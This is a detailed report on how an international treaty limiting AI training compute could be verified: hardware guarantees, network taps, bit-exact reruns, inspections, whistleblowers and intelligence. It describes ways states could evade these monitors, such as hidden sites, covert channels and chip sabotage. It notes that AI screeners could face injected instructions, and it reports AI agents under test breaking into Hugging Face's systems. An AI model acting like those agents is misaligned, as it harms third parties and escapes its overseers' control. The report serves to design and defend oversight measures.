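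The finished weights leave the cluster with a signed certificate. The guarantee processors can reduce the detailed log to a single statement that training used less than 10^26 FLOP, which keeps the exact figure and the training method private. The verifier then has to check that the signature comes from a genuine device running approved firmware, and that nobody has tampered with the device's enclosure.

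The original count is the weakest step. If it comes from the AI chip's own counters, the verifier must again trust the chip's maker. Petrie and Aarne instead propose that the guarantee processor repeat a random part of each calculation and compare the results. Ideally this would take about 1/192 of the computing power of Blackwell, a recent Nvidia chip, which is a lot for a device that is supposed to be small and easy to inspect.

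Like a proof, a certificate covers only the run it describes, so the verifier would still have to account for the rest of the developer's computing capacity.

### What exists today

Ansari rated the 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The deployable ones are mostly administrative or external, such as cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, export controls and physical inspection. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip counting of operations, still require research and development.

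| Mechanism | What exists | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation | Shipping in chips such as the H100 | Near-term for ordinary commercial use; needs research to withstand states |
| TEE checks of a whole workload | TEEs are shipping; checks for treaties are not | Needs research |
| Location by signal delay | Detailed designs | Near-term in software; needs research for tamper-resistant hardware |
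| Off-switches inside the chip | Circuit designs on paper | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power; the rest is on paper | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training runs by several states | No prototype | Speculative |

How much protection these mechanisms need depends on who attacks them. Ansari expects companies trying to avoid a rule to look for firmware flaws or disguise their work, and thinks existing techniques can largely deal with both. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack individual chips, for instance by measuring their power use to extract keys. States can edit circuits with ion beams and take chips apart layer by layer.

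Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The goal should therefore be to ensure that attacks leave evidence, much as the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material even though it cannot prevent it. This is reasonable for physical attacks, which a state has to repeat on every chip. It does not help against a flaw that affects all chips at once, such as a firmware bug or a change made at the factory. Ansari considers compromise of the supply chain the more serious threat from states.

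### Keys, factories and old chips

Critics object that a few mostly American companies design the chips and hold their keys. Petrie and Aarne's answer is that a guarantee processor would accept new rules only if a set number of named parties, for instance three out of five, had signed them. Licences could work the same way. This does not work between two rivals alone, because if both have to sign, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing to renew their licences, and if one signature is enough, each can approve its own violations. Other states that both sides accept would also have to be signatories.

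Shared signatures also don't prevent a manufacturer from secretly keeping copies of the keys inside the chips and using them to forge attestations of work the chips never did. The parties could watch the keys being installed, or have the devices generate them under observation, but either would require access to the production line.

A manufacturer could also build in a hidden flaw. The proposed defence is to publish the guarantee processor's design, then take apart randomly chosen finished devices to check that they match it. This is more practical for a small, simple processor than for a whole AI chip, whose design is a trade secret. A single careful examination could find a flaw present in every device, but if only 1% of devices have it, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 to be fairly sure of finding one. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting processors from three different manufacturers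 and letting the majority decide.

Petrie and colleagues' simpler way to calm fears about control is to leave out enforcement. A FlexHEG that only verifies cannot switch anything off, and its owner decides whether to share its reports. But this gives up much of the advantage over proofs. A chip in a secret building would keep working without sending reports, so the verifier would again have to find it by other means. A FlexHEG that also enforces rules deals best with hidden chips, but it is the version states have most reason to refuse.

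Neither version would cover today's advanced chips, because none of them has a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new design would take about four to eight years to displace older chips from frontier work. Even then, a state could evade the system by stockpiling older chips or secretly making new ones without the device (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). New network cards could bring some existing servers into the system sooner, but not undeclared ones.

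### What the money would buy

Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, which would produce an open prototype for industry to develop further. They think companies will not build it in time by themselves, because none has the right mix of skills and incentives. Petrie and Aarne give a wider range, from $10 million to $100 million, and divide the work into four projects. By their estimates, these add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years before anyone combines the parts:

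- tamper-evident enclosures (2 to 10 person-years)
- a trustworthy guarantee processor (12 to 44)
- software that records exactly which operations the chips perform (about 24)
- software that decides whether those operations comply with a rule (4 for basic rules, and at least 10 more for complex ones)

The last two projects are the safest to start with. Researchers can develop the software on TEEs already on sale, and much of it would carry over to the hardware that replaces them. The enclosures are also a fairly safe investment, since seals and cameras could protect other equipment in a data centre. Petrie and Aarne would give tamper-responding enclosures lower priority, because they expect companies to pay for tamper resistance to protect their own model weights. The guarantee processor is the most expensive project and the most likely to be wasted, as it is of little use unless chip makers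 or data-centre operators agree to install it.

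## The case for retrofitted taps, sensors and recomputation

A retrofit adds verification equipment to existing data centres. Outside devices record the traffic entering and leaving the machines, and the verifier later has a small sample of the work rerun. The verifier does not have to wait years for a new generation of chips, and the prover does not have to prove its calculations mathematically. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published detailed designs and experiments, and two firms began building pilots.

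The fullest plan is Cankaya's working draft, which he published to invite corrections. He presents it as a bet on one design and advises the field to largely give up on building a processor that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, without adding any components, and that even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

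In his design, each side trusts only its own processors, and the two sides' machines check each other. The parts that both sides must trust do no computing. The main one is an optical splitter, in which two strands of glass fibre touch so that light in one is split between both. It gives two parties identical copies of a signal, and an inspector with a microscope can confirm that it is only glass.

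Cankaya wants the equipment for a data centre with $1 billion of hardware to cost less than $100 million, and ideally less than $10 million. He also wants parts that suppliers already make, and records detailed enough that the verifier can check a new rule without installing new equipment. Nobody has yet measured a working system against these targets.

### One request, from cable to verdict

Suppose a user sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. Cankaya's system would handle it as follows:

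1. The question and the answer cross a cable fitted with a network tap, which hashes them along with all the other traffic.
2. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover hashes its own record of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent the correct hashes and nothing else.
3. The prover writes an index of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. When the verifier later samples some hashes, the prover feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its own data centre, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
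5. The room holds at least three small clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the model and tests whether the work obeyed the rules.
6. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the room releases a very short answer, such as the list of hashes that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.

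The verifier's cluster handles the prover's secrets, so the room's outgoing link needs the most protection. A device belonging to the prover converts the outgoing light signal to electricity and sends it on as fresh light at times the prover chooses. This removes any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover passed on the answer unchanged. One small leak remains, because a malicious cluster could deliberately give a wrong verdict and use the disagreement as a signal, so the parties would agree beforehand how many faults to tolerate. Cryptographic proofs would make the room unnecessary, and Cankaya would switch to them if they become practical.

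Rerunning a large model also takes powerful chips, which are too complex for either side to trust completely. Each side would control such chips through a much simpler device. This device gives the chip the inputs but not the result the prover claimed, so a sabotaged chip cannot copy that result. The device then compares the chip's output with the claimed result.

Because the prover keeps its records, the verifier can recheck old work with better software. A cheating prover would have to evade both today's analysis and whatever the verifier might use several years later.

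### Guards and inspections

The taps are useless if the prover can run another cable around them, so the design depends on physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Other sensors would raise an alarm if the servers gave off suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen splitters and other simple parts in a laboratory, but would not need to look inside an AI chip.

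Retrofitting is less of an alternative to inspection than it first appears, because a state would have to accept a rival's equipment in its most sensitive data centres, probably with guards or inspectors as well. Cankaya suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, partly to reassure the prover that nobody is stealing its secrets. His draft does not resolve how to install the devices securely or how to power them.

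### The gateway

A tap that only copies traffic would miss messages hidden in the format or timing of packets. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to remove such messages. It sits between the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic and the network that leads to the AI chips. It hashes each packet's contents, overwrites the header fields that the sender can choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

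Some of the overwritten parts must be random, and whoever picks the random numbers could use them to send signals. So each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret job from getting out, but it does not stop the prover from running one. A hidden job that needs to send out very little could still be worth running, so Cankaya and colleagues would add checks on how much work the chips are doing.

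The device's designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. When they published the design, they had simulated only parts of it in software, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Closing that gap is probably an engineering problem, because other researchers have cleaned packets in a similar way at 100 gigabits per second using a programmable network switch. Taps are ordinary equipment. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network.

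The model's own answers contain by far the largest remaining channel. If a rerun never exactly matches the original, the verifier has to accept small differences, and a prover could hide information in them. The gateway's security therefore depends on how exactly the verifier can repeat the prover's computations.

### Why a rerun gives different numbers

The order in which an AI chip adds numbers affects the rounding, and that order can change from one run to the next. To multiply two large matrices, the software divides the work into tiles, and its choice of tiles depends partly on the batch, the group of requests the chip is handling together. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the service.

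The order of addition also depends on the chip. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to a running total and then adds the next eight, while the newer H100 adds all sixteen at once.

Rounding differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and gave 80 different answers. A verifier can either measure how much variation is normal or reproduce the rounding exactly.

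### Measuring normal variation

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes the statistical approach. A model usually chooses its next token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the prover and the verifier use the same seed, they should make the same choices. The verifier feeds the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model and scores each token by how much higher the copy rated its own choice. The score is zero if the two choices match. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens.

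The researchers tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups ran the model correctly but on different chips or software. Others imitated a provider that was cutting corners or had made a mistake, for instance by storing the weights with only 4 bits each. The method separated the 4-bit models from correctly run ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000.

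The method did less well on the 30-billion-weight model when the honest runs came from a mix of chips. The standard score could no longer reliably detect the two smallest changes, although scores that gave more weight to rare, large differences could. A second version, in which the prover also saves a compressed snapshot of the model's internal values, detected the 4-bit models within about two to four tokens. But a matching snapshot shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

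Karvonen and colleagues had commercial AI services in mind, and verifying a treaty would be harder. They measured performance at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of honest batches, so a verifier who ran 3,000 separate checks would have about 30 false alarms to explain. The verifier also needs the model's weights, which a state would release only inside something like the sealed room. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, which speeds up inference by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check.

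### Reproducing the rounding exactly

Badash and colleagues tried to remove the variation. They sent chosen numbers to the multiplication circuits in Nvidia's chips and worked out the rounding rules from the results. In one test, two large products cancelled out and left only a tiny product. They made the tiny product smaller until it vanished, which revealed how many digits the chip kept. They used these rules to write a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It matched the chips to the last bit in all 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices, across several chip generations and number formats. They left building the simulator into a complete model for later work.

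In June 2026, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, went further and reproduced a complete model. He first ran several open models on standard software and found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit if five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's weights
- the software
- the way the chips divided the work
- the batch size

The exceptions were some heavily compressed models, whose software added numbers in whatever order the chip's parallel parts finished.

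He then wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every rounding step, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. For one of the two main parts of each layer, it matched four types of Nvidia chip exactly. For the other part, attention, it matched all 71 million values he compared on a 4,000-token text. He also checked a complete pass through the model.

Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the prover would have to log just one extra number for each step. Checking also takes little computing power. A verifier that samples 3,200 answers a day has a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports one record in a thousand. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that the basic arithmetic for these checks would keep about three server processors busy. Emulating the rounding would take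 at least ten times as much computation, or about 30 processors. Checking ten times as many samples of very long texts would need a few thousand processors, which is still few compared with a cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

Exact reruns would also help detect a prover that secretly added work to a batch or changed its software, because either would usually change how the numbers round. Cankaya found exceptions in which different batch sizes gave identical results. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses software whose results do not depend on the batch, which it says slows its systems very little. This makes answers easier to reproduce but removes a clue about hidden work.

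These results make recomputation look much more practical than it did when the verifier had to tolerate approximate matches. Badash and colleagues support the account of how the chips round, but the evidence for a complete model comes from one researcher, who also wrote the design that depends on it. He tested the emulator only on Nvidia chips and on a model far smaller than the leading ones. Most leading models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which his emulator does not yet cover, although he expects it to need no new kinds of arithmetic. Paying another team to repeat the work on a larger model would be a good early use of money, since the rest of his design is less useful if exact reruns fail.

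### Memory wipes and power sensors

Taps record what moves between machines, but a verifier may also want to know what a machine holds. For example, before a cluster switches tasks, the verifier might want to be sure that no secret model remains in its memory.

In a memory wipe, the verifier fills the machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns every piece correctly has no room left for anything else. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their built-in disks.

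The machine must also answer quickly, because otherwise it could store the data on a neighbour and fetch it when asked. Reading local memory takes roughly a tenth of a microsecond, and fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can use this difference to tell one server's memory from another's. Disconnecting the machine during the wipe would avoid the problem but add downtime. He treats these checks as an optional addition to the taps.

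Power sensors are easier to install because they sit outside the servers and never touch the prover's data. Besides revealing training disguised as inference, they can help check the other records. If the declared work accounts for only part of the electricity a cluster used, the verifier has a reason to ask for more samples.

### Where the case is weakest

Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, and only text, files, instructions and little else must cross the tapped cables. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge matrices over a much faster internal network. The verifier can treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit and see little of what happens inside, or it can tap the internal links, probably recording only a random sample of the traffic. The hardware firm Amodo is studying whether simple splitters work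 at the internal network's speeds.

Training is also harder to repeat, because the backward pass sometimes uses software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can choose software that avoids this, and Cankaya notes that some leading developers already prefer it because it makes their training more stable. But neither Cankaya, nor Karvonen and colleagues, nor Badash and colleagues reproduced a complete training step. For now, recomputation gives better evidence that users are getting an approved model than that a training run stayed under a limit.

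A rerun can confirm that the model wrote a particular answer, but someone still has to judge whether it was part of, say, a covert influence campaign. Cankaya expects AI systems to do much of this work inside the sealed room, because there would be millions of records to screen. These systems make mistakes, and the text they inspect could contain instructions meant to mislead them.

Exact reruns would rule out rounding as an explanation for a mismatch, but accidental faults could still cause one. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from failures that Meta recorded while training a model, that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Some would cut answers short or damage records. The clusters in the sealed room would probably also produce different results at times, because they must use different hardware and software so that one attack can't compromise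 them all. Peacetime tests of the usual error rate would have to cover these faults too.

Like proofs, taps do nothing about undeclared sites, which both the gateway paper and Cankaya's wider design leave out of scope.

### The pilots

Two firms have moved from writing papers to building equipment, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in 2026, describes both projects. Amodo is building a recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on memory wipes, power analysis and the design of the taps. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

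Both firms stand to gain if governments pay for verification, and the article is partly an appeal for support. It describes two projects still in progress and reports no results, so it shows that testing has begun but gives little evidence about whether the methods work. Lucid's project could be especially informative because the firm does not control the attacks. Even a successful test on a few racks would leave out the hardest conditions, which are a full-size cluster, a hostile state that owns the building, and guards who have to watch it for years.

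### What to fund first

The cheapest useful projects are building a working gateway, independently testing exact reruns on a large model, and trying to reproduce one complete training step. Each would show fairly quickly whether part of the design fails.

Securing whole data centres against hidden signals will probably take longer. Governments already know how to shield rooms that hold secrets, but Cankaya points out that suppliers make equipment such as power-line filters in small numbers and assemble and test much of it by hand. A verifier can tolerate a small leak, so it could use less effective equipment, but manufacturers would have to produce it cheaply and in bulk. Until they can, physical security may delay a retrofit even if the taps are ready.

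## The case for inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence

Retrofitted equipment is useless without guards and inspectors, and some researchers would have people do much more than guard it. Inspectors could count chips, employees could report what their employers hide, and intelligence services could search for secret sites. Supporters point out that these methods need little new technology and that states have decades of practice in negotiating them, from missile treaties to the ban on chemical weapons.

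Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms and estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce them. They rated whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, human spying, satellite images and financial intelligence "High", with each taking under a year, and FlexHEG devices "Medium", taking two to five years. They argue that access can often stand in for missing technology. For example, a verifier who can enter a data centre and count the chips doesn't need chips that report their own location.

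These ratings describe how ready a method is, not how much cheating it would catch. "High" means only that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle. They also assumed worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the 9/11 attacks, and had low confidence in most of the figures. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, but consider the effectiveness of all three unclear.

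### Counting chips

A chip count starts with each state declaring its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the list. If a state declares 5 million chips and secretly moves 5,000 of them elsewhere, one declared chip in a thousand is missing. Inspectors who check 3,000 chips drawn at random from the whole list then have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Plain serial numbers are easy to copy, and chips can move between visits, so Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and controls on what leaves the building.

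The sample can reveal listed chips that have gone missing, but not chips that the state never declared. Nobody has kept a central record of the millions of chips already sold. New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a chip factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

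Inspectors still cannot see what the chips compute. Wasil and colleagues accept that data-centre inspections would probably need chips that log their own activity before they could detect forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart propose a partial substitute, which is to divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. Training needs far more traffic between chips than answering questions does, so this would make large training runs very inefficient. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. However, a group could still train a small model, and inspectors would have no evidence about which model is running.

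Inspectors could also visit the developers, read their code and training records, and question their staff. A state could evade these visits by moving the forbidden work to an organisation it has not registered as an AI developer.

### Getting insiders to talk

Interviews can expose a violation that employees meant to hide, because employees who agree to lie have to keep their stories consistent. Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, so that interviewers can't use them to collect trade secrets.

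Whistleblowers need a way to come forward unnoticed. Encrypted messages don't help an employee if the state has compromised their computer or is watching their home. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier secure a building near the laboratory and that the prover regularly send its relevant employees there. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit would not reveal who had reported something.

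Inside, an employee could read what the prover has declared about the employee's own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's supervisors can see. An engineer who knows of no violation may still notice that the declaration gives a project far fewer chips than it used.

Both groups of researchers would offer asylum to people who report a breach. Another option is to reward them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Wasil and colleagues report that its whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Rewards also give people a reason to invent allegations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation.

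A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Developers publicly credited 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 529 for Llama 3. If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will. A state could cut this to about 26% by telling only 30 people, or by frightening all 300 until each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows how likely an AI engineer under surveillance is to report a violation.

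The most serious objection to relying on insiders is that an authoritarian state can choose loyal people, watch them, and punish the relatives left behind by anyone who takes asylum. Baker and colleagues concede that strict secrecy and loyalty might defeat their programme. The programme would also work better in countries where people are freer to speak, so two rivals could sign the same terms and learn very different amounts about each other.

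AI may also reduce the number of potential informants as it takes over more engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. They note that a state could remove this behaviour, though the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

Insiders can also protect technical methods. A state would need hardware security experts to sabotage a verification device, and one academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has between 100 and 200 of them. A verifier could plausibly give most of them a chance to report sabotage.

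### Evidence from outside

Five of Wasil and colleagues' ten methods need little or no help from the suspected state:

- satellite and aerial images, including infrared images that show heat
- whistleblowers
- data on electricity use
- customs records
- financial records

They call these national technical means, though in arms control that term usually covers a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, not whistleblowers. Three more methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting, depend on the chips themselves.

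Customs records could show a sudden rise in AI chip imports beyond what a country's declared data centres would need. Banks could flag large purchases of specialised equipment. A verifier could estimate a site's computing from its electricity use, though only roughly.

Intelligence services could also recruit sources inside ministries and laboratories, intercept messages between developers and chip suppliers, and break into computer networks. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills to build frontier models or advanced chips, and checking that they are not working on a secret project.

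Few states can do all this. Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on stronger ones' interest in watching each other. If the United States and China were both parties to an agreement, each would have good reason to monitor the other. But a state that makes an accusation may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 *New York Times* report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of the data-centre company Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset. The company already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Under a treaty, other members would want to know how the officials had reached that conclusion.

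One solution is to use intelligence to trigger inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice when a member suspects a breach, and Wasil and colleagues propose the same for data centres. The accusing state would have to name a site but not explain how it learned about it. The inspectors' findings could then be shown to everyone. This works only if the inspectors arrive before the accused state can empty the building.

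### A hidden data centre, step by step

Suppose a state secretly builds a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart put the power use of that many chips at about 130 megawatts, which by their figures would supply roughly 120,000 American homes. The project would leave traces in roughly this order:

| Stage | Trace | Who could notice | How the state might hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
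| Decision and budget | Orders, contracts and payments | Officials, finance and legal staff, foreign spies, banks | Tell few people; pay through shell companies |
| Buying chips | Unexplained imports, or chips missing from declared sites | Suppliers' staff, customs analysts, inspectors | Use older chips or make them at home |
| Construction | A large building with heavy power and cooling equipment | Satellite analysts, builders, local residents | Build underground or inside another facility |
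| Switching on | Heat and electricity use | Infrared satellites, grid staff, spies with access to grid data | Build next to a power plant; pump heat into a lake or the sea |
| Training | Researchers whose work doesn't match what they declare | Colleagues, interviewers, signals and cyber intelligence | Use a small, isolated team |

The people who plan a secret AI project know about it first, but they are also the ones the state can choose most carefully. The first evidence outsiders could act on would probably be the chips or the building. Later signs are harder to hide, but by the time the site draws full power, the state may be only months from a finished model.

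Hiding a secret AI project from one detection method can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts its data centre under water to hide it from satellites. The state might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there, and that company's staff might reveal the project.

A careful state would split the project up. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and assume for illustration that training across them costs 30% more. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little to detect from electricity data. About 500 data centres worldwide already have capacities above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think looking for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would rely mainly on tracking the chips. Just as many chips would be missing if the project were split, and 20 sites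 would probably need more builders, suppliers and technicians who might talk.

The computing needed for a violation also shrinks over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. A training run that needed 10,000 chips in one year would then need only about 1,100 two years later. Inspections and intelligence, like compute limits, therefore suit rules about the largest projects.

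### Outsiders inside the laboratories

A few American companies already have something close to a resident inspector. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have.

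Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want access during development. They have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, while the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the reasoning also applies to treaties, because an inspector who sees only finished models would miss forbidden work done along the way.

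According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. A treaty verifier would often need to know the design, because the amount of computing in a training run depends partly on it.

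UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing permanent inspectors in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people could spend most of their time just keeping up with a frontier laboratory's documents.

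In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which six technology companies signed in late September. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

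Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The evaluators' independence is also a concern, since the companies choose them. For a treaty, these arrangements are most useful as a trial of whether outsiders can work among a laboratory's secrets for months without leaking them. They can't show how a laboratory would treat inspectors from a rival state, because the evaluators are there by invitation.

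Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory.

### Legal protection for insiders

American law gives AI insiders little protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. An international agreement could help, because breaking its limits would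 be clearly illegal once national law adopted them.

California's AI safety law protects whistleblowers, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A federal bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a failure to deal with specific dangers. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in November, after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in September. In the European Union, the AI Act extends an existing directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act.

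Congress is also considering outside audits. The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, would require advanced developers to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). A separate draft, reported in September, would override state AI laws, which could put California's protections at risk (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau and colleagues found it unclear what form AI legislation would take.

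All these laws protect employees from their employers, but in the hardest treaty case, the government that enforces the law would be the one breaking the agreement. Better American or European statutes would help regulators check companies but do little for an engineer in a state that wants to keep its violation secret. That engineer needs the neutral building and the offer of asylum, which only the agreement can provide.

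### What is left to research

Passing laws and admitting inspectors is mostly up to governments, so research money would go mainly into testing how well these methods work. Wasil and colleagues propose exercises in which one team plans a hidden data centre, another works out how to find it, and the first then tries to evade those methods. These exercises need no new hardware and could show which search methods miss small, scattered sites.

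Interviews need a different kind of trial. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and a willing laboratory could go further by giving some employees an invented breach to conceal. Researchers could then measure how often trained interviewers discover it, and how much that depends on how many people know about it. Volunteers in a safe country would have much less to fear from talking than real conspirators, so the trial would probably overstate how often interviews succeed.

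## The case for funding several methods at once

Cryptographic proofs and network taps cannot reveal a data centre that the verifier does not know about, and an inspector who finds one still cannot see what its chips compute. Many researchers want to fund several methods at once, both because a combination should be harder to evade than a single method and because nobody yet knows which methods will work.

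### Six layers

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed version of the argument. They divide the verifier's job into four tasks: confirming that the prover did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that no large hidden computing capacity exists. They use "layer" to mean a set of similar methods that together cover all four tasks.

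| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The fullest view of what the chips compute | The verifier must trust the chip's suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A record of the data passing between machines | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns | A check that the declared work accounts for what the chips did | Wide margins of error |
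| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any kind of violation, with little preparation | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in a cover story | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the prover's cooperation | Other states cannot easily check it |

The sensor-based layer needs several methods at once, because the prover has a way to cheat if any one is missing. Power meters indicate how much work the chips did in total. Rerunning samples on trusted chips shows whether the declared work was real, and tests on the declared models and data show whether it followed the rules. Tracking chips from the factory onward guards against their use at hidden sites.

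Baker and colleagues claim that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own. This is partly true by definition, because a set of methods counts as a layer only if it covers every task. A funder cannot infer from it how often a layer would catch cheating. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and the effectiveness of the other three is uncertain. A full version could also be very expensive. If the security features in existing chips proved inadequate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their plan, though broad, leaves out zero-knowledge proofs.

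A prover has to beat the verifier at only one of the four tasks, so the total number of methods matters less than how well the verifier can do the hardest task. Three independent methods that each miss 20% of violations at declared data centres would together miss 0.8%. But if the verifier has only one way of finding hidden data centres, and it misses half of them, the prover will build a hidden one and have an even chance of success, which a fourth method at the declared sites would not change.

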